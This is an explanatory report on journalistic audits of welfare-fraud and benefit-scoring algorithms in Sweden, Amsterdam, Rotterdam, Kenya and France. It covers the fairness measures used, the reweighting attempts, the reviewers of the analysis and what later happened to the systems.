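Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them over 1.5 times as often. Its flags on women were also right less often than its flags on men. The agency could argue that averages don't matter because the model is meant to find only the riskiest cases, one applicant in 190, and perhaps more of those are women. But if that explained the gap, its flags on women should have been right at least as often as its flags on men.

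The random sample is small, with about 587 women and 460 men. In a random check of the same benefit, the agency found mistakes in 20.2 percent of applications. If about a fifth of the people in the sample made a mistake, chance alone could produce a gap of around five percentage points between women and men, in either direction. For women to make mistakes 1.5 times as often as men, the real gap would have to be about eight points. The sample is too small to prove that women and men make mistakes equally often, but it is large enough to make the 1.5 times explanation unlikely.

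The agency has a better case on foreign background. Among people the model selected, investigators found mistakes 1.20 times as often for those of foreign background as for those of Swedish background. They also found mistakes more often among selected people who had no degree or had low earnings. An official who wants each investigation to find a mistake therefore has a reason to keep selecting from these groups.

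Yet all three groups accounted for a larger share of the people selected than of the mistakes in the random sample. Both results can be true because the model found so few of the mistakes. If a fifth of applicants made a mistake, there were almost 200,000 to find, and 5,082 investigations could have uncovered less than 3 percent of them. Men, people of Swedish background, graduates and higher earners were more likely to make a mistake that the model didn't flag.

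The four gaps may also overlap. People without degrees tend to earn less, so a model that reacted to income alone would flag more of them too. The reporters received a separate version of the dataset for each characteristic and could not link them, so they could not separate these effects or examine combined groups such as women of foreign background. They also didn't have the model, so they couldn't run a flip test like the one they had used in Rotterdam. The results cover only 2017.

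The outcome data also don't record intent, yet the agency has justified its models by pointing to widespread fraud. It estimates that it wrongly pays out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) a year under this benefit, and attributes 800 million of that to deliberate cheating. To get the fraud figure, it took a random sample of applications and counted any with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, although nobody had investigated what the parents intended. Under that rule, almost a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraudulent. The reporters found that a cutoff of four days would reduce the share to just over 6 percent.

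### The agency's own test and its reply

After criticism from its supervisor, the ISF, the Social Insurance Agency questioned whether the ISF's tests were accepted ways of measuring equal treatment, and then designed its own. The reporters obtained the agency's procedure through a records request and applied it to the 2017 data.

The agency first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. The agency runs a second check only if the group fails the first, comparing the group's share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes the model found. A difference of more than 10 percentage points is a failure. If a group fails both checks, the agency's legal department decides whether to use the model anyway.

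Every group except people with higher education passed the first check. Their share had halved, but they passed the second check. The agency could therefore have kept using the model unchanged.

The reporters object that the limits are far too loose. Men were about 44 percent of the random sample, so their share of those selected would have to halve to 22 percent before the model failed. It could select about three and a half times as many women as men and still pass. The model would also pass the second check if it selected 100 women and 100 men, and investigators found mistakes by 40 of the women and 60 of the men. Women would then be half of those selected and 40 percent of the correct flags, a difference of exactly 10 points. The agency also skips the second check for any group that passes the first, and never tests combinations such as women of foreign background.

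Any test of this kind needs some tolerance, and the agency was at least checking for unequal treatment. But it would not reveal the results or how often it had used the procedure. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026), a broader review of seven government bodies including the Social Insurance Agency, found that they usually took preventive measures without first analysing where ethnic discrimination might arise in their own work.

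The agency did not dispute the reporters' figures, but Anders Viseth, its head of analytics, said of the model's selections, "We do not consider them to be a disadvantage," according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*. He argued that a human investigator always makes the final decision. A spokesperson added that applicants entitled to the benefit will receive it whether or not the system flags them.

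The harm the reporters measured comes before any decision to refuse benefits, so a careful investigator can prevent a wrong refusal but not that harm. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* points out that the agency delays payments while it investigates, and that some parents were left without money for basics. Fraud investigators can also search social media accounts, obtain bank data and question neighbours. The spokesperson also said that a flag does not automatically lead to an investigation, but the agency investigated all 5,082 people in the data. When asked why it had an equal-treatment procedure if selection was harmless, the agency replied only that it was "appropriate". Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reported that the agency has since stopped using the model.

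### Amsterdam's first test of Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted its model, Smart Check, to replace caseworkers in the first screening of welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

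The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens show how much depends on the choice of measure:

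| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

Amsterdam judged the model by its false positive share, the share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on efficiency. The false positive share is also practical to measure, since staff need to check only the flagged applications and count the rest. But it makes the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants look smaller. The non-Dutch figure is 1.29 times the Dutch one by false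 positive share and 1.70 times by false positive rate. The ratios differ because the false positive rate covers only applicants who had done nothing wrong, and they made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in the data.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Dividing the false positive share in the table by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants who were not worth investigating. This is 53 percent for Dutch applicants (13.70 / 25.86) and 40 percent for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 / 43.88). The base rates, the shares who were worth investigating, are therefore about 47 and 60 percent.

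These figures don't show how often Dutch and non-Dutch residents break the rules, because caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries, and the city admitted that deciding what was worth investigating was partly subjective. But the auditors used the figures as the base rates against which they measured the model, and these rates limit which measures can be equal for both groups.

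The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If *p* is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FDR the false discovery rate and FNR the false negative rate, then:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

For Dutch applicants this is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 0.26, and for non-Dutch applicants it is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 0.44. Both results match the table.

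If the city made the false discovery and false negative rates equal for the two groups, the last two factors would be the same, but the first would still be 0.89 for the Dutch group and 1.48 for the non-Dutch group. The non-Dutch false positive rate would therefore have to be about 1.67 times the Dutch one. When base rates differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot have all three error rates equal across groups.

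The theorem rules out equality on all three error rates at once, but it does not rule out reducing several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger claim than the theorem supports when it writes that if base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in false discovery rates, in flagging rates or in both.

Amsterdam's numbers provide a counterexample. Suppose the city left its treatment of Dutch applicants unchanged but flagged only 263 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 104 of them wrongly. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of about 26 percent and a false discovery rate of about 40 percent. The gap in flagging rates would shrink from 18 percentage points to 8, and the gap in false positive shares would also shrink slightly.

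The city could get this result by picking non-Dutch applicants almost at random. It would then catch only 27 percent of the non-Dutch applications that warranted investigation, compared with 44 percent of the Dutch ones, so the gap in false negative rates would widen. A city can therefore narrow the gap on every measure in the table by making its model worse for one group, which is a reason to look at missed cases too.

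### Reweighting and the live pilot

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias by reweighting its training data, so that some records counted more than others in training. Among applicants worth investigating, the city gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, so inputs that stood in for nationality became less useful for predicting who was worth investigating.

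After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, the measure the city had chosen. But the gap in their false discovery rates grew. The model had already treated full-time parents and people without children unequally, and that gap grew too. The city had not noticed the effect on parents because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a simulation study, describes such side effects. It recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting, since overall accuracy and parity measures can hide the harm.

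The city then used the model on almost 1,600 real applications. Accounts differ on when this pilot ran. Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August 2023, while Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, says officials set March as the start. The city's public entry for the system, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, gives April to July.

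The accounts also differ on the role of caseworkers. In the MIT Technology Review version, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the register, an employee checked each application the model flagged, and staff could still refer others for investigation. If the pilot ran this way, humans did not screen every application independently.

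The model was now biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Earlier internal tests had suggested a 20 percent improvement in accuracy.

The extra flags are easier to explain than the reversal of the bias. Lighthouse attributes them to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. More than half of the training records were labeled "investigation worthy", a far higher share than the city could expect among ordinary applicants.

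Part of it may be chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 percent gap would mean it had wrongly flagged 98 of the women. Chance can easily produce a difference of 18 people in a group that size. The staff who review the flags may have contributed too. A flag counts as wrong only if they decide that the application did not need investigating. If they are quicker to suspect foreigners, they will confirm more of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, and the model will appear to make fewer mistakes about those applicants.

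Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

### The comparison with caseworkers

Before the pilot, the city ran the same bias test on its own caseworkers. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The pilot showed the same pattern, while the first model had shown the opposite. As in the pilot, the nationality finding depends on who decides that a suspicion was wrong, which weakens it.

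The staff who built Smart Check thought the comparison was a reason to continue. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing. That was reasonable given how few cases there were, but it would have meant experimenting for longer on people who needed the money. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision", because it returned applicants to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

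Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city informally, opposed the project before the pilot. He warned officials that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of subgroups such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes. The damage to parents supports his general worry about side effects, but Berkers is right that caseworkers can also be biased against people with particular combinations of traits.

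De Zwart also questions whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its residents will do, which he thinks nobody can predict. His objection would stand even if the model made fewer errors or the caseworkers did worse. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, also objected on principle, telling the city in March 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. One of its members, Anke van der Vliet, agreed that the existing system discriminated too, and said the council had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

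## Partner newsrooms, outside checks and use by others

Lighthouse Reports publishes its audits with other newsrooms, which also do part of the reporting. For its Rotterdam audit, Lighthouse handled the records requests and the analysis, then approached the American magazine WIRED. The two worked together for six months on a four-part series. WIRED supplied editors, designers and reporters who already covered technology. Its data reporter Dhruv Mehrotra, who had helped The Markup investigate crime-prediction software in 2021, checked the methodology for mistakes.

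Vers Beton, a local Rotterdam outlet, knew the city and had contacts there. The reporters spent months looking for people who would talk about being investigated, and many were afraid to. Geiger recounts in his Pulitzer Center guide that the team visited community centres and welfare lawyers and searched Facebook groups. Three reporters from Lighthouse and Vers Beton then spent weeks sitting in on informal mothers' groups, because the tests had shown that single mothers with a migration background got especially high scores. The interviews also helped the reporters choose which personas to test. This was efficient, but it means the personal stories illustrate the statistics and can't independently confirm them.

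These stories also drew on welfare recipients' GDPR requests for their own data. One man, Oran, learned that his mental-health struggles had contributed to his score. If someone has a high score, the model probably selected them, but a tip could have led to their selection instead.

The data team at Follow the Money, a Dutch partner, examined how design choices had made the model unfit for its purpose. Another Dutch partner, the radio programme VPRO Argos, covered the investigation itself.

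Geiger later wished he had brought in national newsrooms sooner. In France, Le Monde was involved from the start and analysed the code with Lighthouse. In Sweden, Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet sent dozens of requests and went to court twice. One of their three articles tested the Social Insurance Agency's claim of widespread cheating against criminal-justice records. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving the benefit for parents of sick children, and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These figures weaken the agency's claim, but they don't measure how many parents cheated, because intent is hard to prove in court.

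Amsterdam invited Lighthouse to watch while it developed Smart Check. Lighthouse published the results with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the American magazine MIT Technology Review.

### Checking the analysis before publication

Before running the Rotterdam tests, the team asked computer scientists, statisticians and human-rights experts to review its plan, and these reviewers checked the work again afterwards. The first review was the more valuable safeguard, because reporters who already have their results may be tempted to favour the test that produces the largest gap. The team also added a footnote to every claim and number in the story and the methodology, citing the supporting result.

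For the Swedish audit, Lighthouse Reports named eight outside reviewers, including Alexandra Chouldechova, whose formula explains why error rates can't all be equal, and Eike Petersen, who co-wrote the paper proposing the "equal burden" test that the reporters used. The reviewers were well qualified, but the reporters had chosen them, and Petersen was reviewing the use of his own idea. The process was closer to expert advice than to a journal's anonymous peer review.

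A third reviewer, David Nolan, worked for Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab. When the findings came out, Amnesty International (2024) called for Sweden to stop using the system immediately and disclosed in the same press release that it had reviewed the analysis. Amnesty's support therefore does not count as a second, independent finding.

Reporters often give the subject of an investigation a few days or even hours to respond. Lighthouse sent Rotterdam its full methodology and results and gave the city three weeks to respond. The city called the findings "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable". A long deadline gives an agency time to prepare its defence, but also lets its data scientists look for errors before publication.

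Lighthouse then published its code and results on GitHub. The Swedish release includes the complete dataset, so anyone can recalculate the gaps between groups. For Rotterdam, outsiders have the model file but only synthetic records to run through it, so they can check how the model behaves but not the exact percentages the reporters got from the real records.

### The cost, and when to skip the audit

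The Rotterdam investigation took about two years. Geiger calls the wider project "a huge exercise in trial and error" and says the team was slow to see which stories the material from each country could support.

He argues that a newsroom doesn't need machine-learning experts, only a small team that combines data reporters with people who know the community. That may describe the core team, but it understates how much help the team had. In Pocket's *How to Investigate an Algorithm*, the WIRED editor Andrew Couts says the Rotterdam story took dozens of people, including engineers and designers. The team also had academic reviewers, whom a small local paper might struggle to find.

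Geiger also warns that explaining a complex algorithm can leave no room for anything else in a story. In Spain, where the team had less technical access, it reported on the caseworkers who used the social services' algorithms every day. Interviews with caseworkers can reveal whether they follow a score, ignore it or misunderstand it, which reporters can't learn from a model file. A full audit makes more sense when an official has made a claim that only testing can settle, as Rotterdam's alderman did when he said the algorithm contained no bias.

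### Who has reused the work

The most direct reuse is a public website that lets visitors run Rotterdam's model. Lighthouse calls it a reconstruction, but it uses the city's actual model file. Sam Lavigne, who made the site, explains in *Rotterdam Risk Scores* that visitors fill in any of the 315 inputs, translated from Dutch, and the site calculates a score and shows the path through all 500 decision trees. The arts organisation V2_ (2025) also credits the work to Lavigne and dates it to 2023. He built it with Lighthouse and two American organisations that support artists and journalists, and Amy Qu helped. He wanted to expose the model's complexity rather than simplify it, so the site is better for exploring single cases than for learning which groups the model disadvantages.

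Versluis's bachelor's thesis, which relied on Lighthouse's synthetic data, is also direct reuse.

Between May 2022 and April 2024, Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab studied the fraud-control algorithms of the Danish welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark. It started partly from documents on the algorithms that Lighthouse gave it, and added its own records requests and 34 interviews. One model scores a person's "foreign affiliation" from their ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Another, called Really Single, is meant to predict whether someone who claims to live alone has a partner, and one of its inputs is an "atypical" living arrangement.

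The agency gave Amnesty redacted documents but refused full access to code and data, and turned down a joint audit. It said it had no demographic data on the people it scored and continually overwrote its records of high-risk cases. Amnesty could therefore identify inputs likely to disadvantage migrants and large households, but couldn't measure how often the models wrongly flagged them. A stronger records law wouldn't have solved this, because the agency hadn't kept the results.

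Geiger now teaches the method. At the 2025 Global Investigative Journalism Conference, he and his co-presenters called it a "glass box" approach, in which reporters use records requests and inside sources to learn how a model works, usually a fairly simple one run by a government. They recommended "black box" testing, done from the outside, for more advanced systems run by companies. Geiger also recorded a masterclass video for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, and Lighthouse's GitHub page includes a repository for workshops. These materials don't show how many newsrooms have gone on to obtain a model.

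### Similar work by others

Other people have asked the same questions without using Lighthouse's material. At The Markup, Feathers was investigating an algorithm that several American benefit programmes used to detect fraud, but was getting much less information than Lighthouse had. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained contracts for fraud-detection software from the company Pondera Solutions. The contracts required validation tests, but when the group asked for the results, agencies resisted or said they were confidential. Ten years after Michigan launched its unemployment system, a lawyer for people it had wrongly accused still didn't know whether he had seen the actual algorithm. These investigators knew what to ask for but struggled to get access, which Lighthouse's template can't guarantee.

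The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had more success with an agency's own tests. It used a records request to obtain an internal assessment of the model that vets claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. According to Computer Weekly, the February 2024 assessment found statistically significant differences in who the model referred for investigation for every protected characteristic analysed.

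Galdón-Clavell's academic audit, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), had far more outcome data than any of Lighthouse's welfare cases. It covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency. Men and women had almost the same results overall, but the agency shortlisted women for mid-salary jobs 0.786 times as often as the comparison group. Staff chose the search terms and reviewed the results, so an audit of the software alone could have missed where such gaps arose. The supplier didn't give the software's matching rules to the auditors or even to the agency.

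### The Kenyan audit

Lighthouse Reports also audited an algorithm outside Europe, working with the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) is about a model that sets health-insurance premiums rather than looking for fraud. Kenyans in informal work must pay 2.75 percent of their income, but few have official income records, so the Social Health Authority estimates income from 43 facts about a household, such as its type of roof.

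Africa Uncensored requested the formula, inputs and weights in August 2025. The authority refused to acknowledge the request until the Ombudsman ordered it to respond, and then released the formula and inputs but not the weights. The reporters could estimate the weights because the model was trained on a government survey of 17,000 households, which they obtained from the national statistics bureau. They rebuilt the model on 80 percent of the households and tested it on the rest, according to Lighthouse Reports' methodology.

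The rebuilt model overestimated the consumption of 80 percent of the poorest households, which would make their premiums too high. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60 percent of the wealthiest. Lighthouse acknowledges that linear regression, the method Kenya used, inherently produces this pattern because it pulls predictions towards the average.

The size of the pull toward the average depends on R², the share of the variation that a model explains, which was 0.46 for rural households. The model predicts the logarithm of consumption, and on that scale a household's predicted distance from the average is typically R² times its true distance. A rural household that consumes half as much as a typical one would therefore get a prediction of about 73 percent of the typical level (0.5^0.46), making its premium about 45 percent too high.

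Any imperfect regression would produce the same pattern, to a different degree, so the result isn't evidence of a mistake specific to Kenya. It is still a strong argument against using such predictions to set bills for poor people. Survey errors may exaggerate the pattern somewhat, since some households will look very poor only because the survey recorded too little of their spending.

The authority was also warned before the system's launch in 2024. The reporters obtained a report in which IDinsight, a consultancy the authority had hired, called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". When the reporters tested the consultants' proposed changes, the share of correct classifications fell from 54 to 47 percent. The rebuilt model may differ from the real one, because the authority may have taken steps it didn't disclose. The authority didn't answer Lighthouse's detailed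 questions, but People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* reported that it publicly explained its calculations after Africa Uncensored's story.

Reporters can't easily repeat this approach with fraud models, because those are usually trained on an agency's confidential case files rather than on a survey that outsiders can obtain.

### What happened to the systems

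Some accounts give the reporting too much credit. Rotterdam stopped using its algorithm in 2021, but Van Schie and colleagues write that it did so in 2023, after Lighthouse's investigation. According to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data risked producing biased results. Amsterdam also ended its pilot well before Lighthouse published, because of the city's own test results.

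An earlier Dutch investigation had the clearest effect. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes the "fraudescorekaart", a crude scorecard that more than a hundred municipalities had used over two decades. Lighthouse obtained it and rebuilt its calculations with VPRO and the newspaper NRC in 2022. According to the Dutch technology publication Computable, some municipalities had kept using the scorecard despite a court ruling against a similar system and an appeal from their own national association, and stopped only after critical media reports. The trade union FNV then opened a contact point where benefit recipients could check whether a municipality had used the scorecard on them, according to FNV's *Fraudescorekaart Meldpunt*.

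Sweden's data-protection authority began inspecting the Social Insurance Agency's model in June 2025, seven months after the investigation came out. Computer Weekly reported that the journalism had prompted the inspection. The agency took the model out of use while the inspection was under way. In November 2025 the authority closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful, because it was no longer running.

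The agency said it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on parents' absences from work. Both reasons are plausible, but the agency had kept the model after its supervisor criticised it in 2018 and its own data-protection officer questioned the system's legality in a 2020 note. The reporting and the inspection probably made it harder to keep the model.

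In France, CNAF replaced its model in January 2026 and published the new code, inputs and weights. It said new rules and pre-filled income declarations had made a new model necessary, and that the risk of discrimination had guided the design. An ethics committee that includes outside experts and representatives of claimants had begun meeting in March 2025. During a transition expected to last until about 2027, CNAF is using two versions, one with 17 inputs for periods before pre-filled declarations and one with 11 for periods after, compared with 33 inputs in the 2014–2020 model.

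CNAF left out nationality, gender, address and place of residence. The published lists also omit the claimant's age and any specific input for disability benefits, both of which affected scores in the older model. But the new versions still use income and whether a guardian manages the person's file. The guardian input could act as a stand-in for disability. CNAF published no comparison of error rates between groups.

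The agency stresses that the algorithm selects fewer than 1 percent of its 31.5 million annual checks, but most of those 31.5 million are automatic data comparisons. The algorithm selects about 160,000, or 6.5 percent, of the 2.5 million checks that inspectors carry out each year on documents or in person.

The legal challenge grew out of the campaigners' work rather than the journalists'. La Quadrature du Net had itself obtained and analysed versions of the source code. On 15 October 2024 it led a coalition that asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring system, according to *France*, a statement by Amnesty International, one of the fourteen other members. The case was still pending when La Quadrature du Net filed its 2026 brief. By then CNAF had replaced the model that was running when the coalition went to court.
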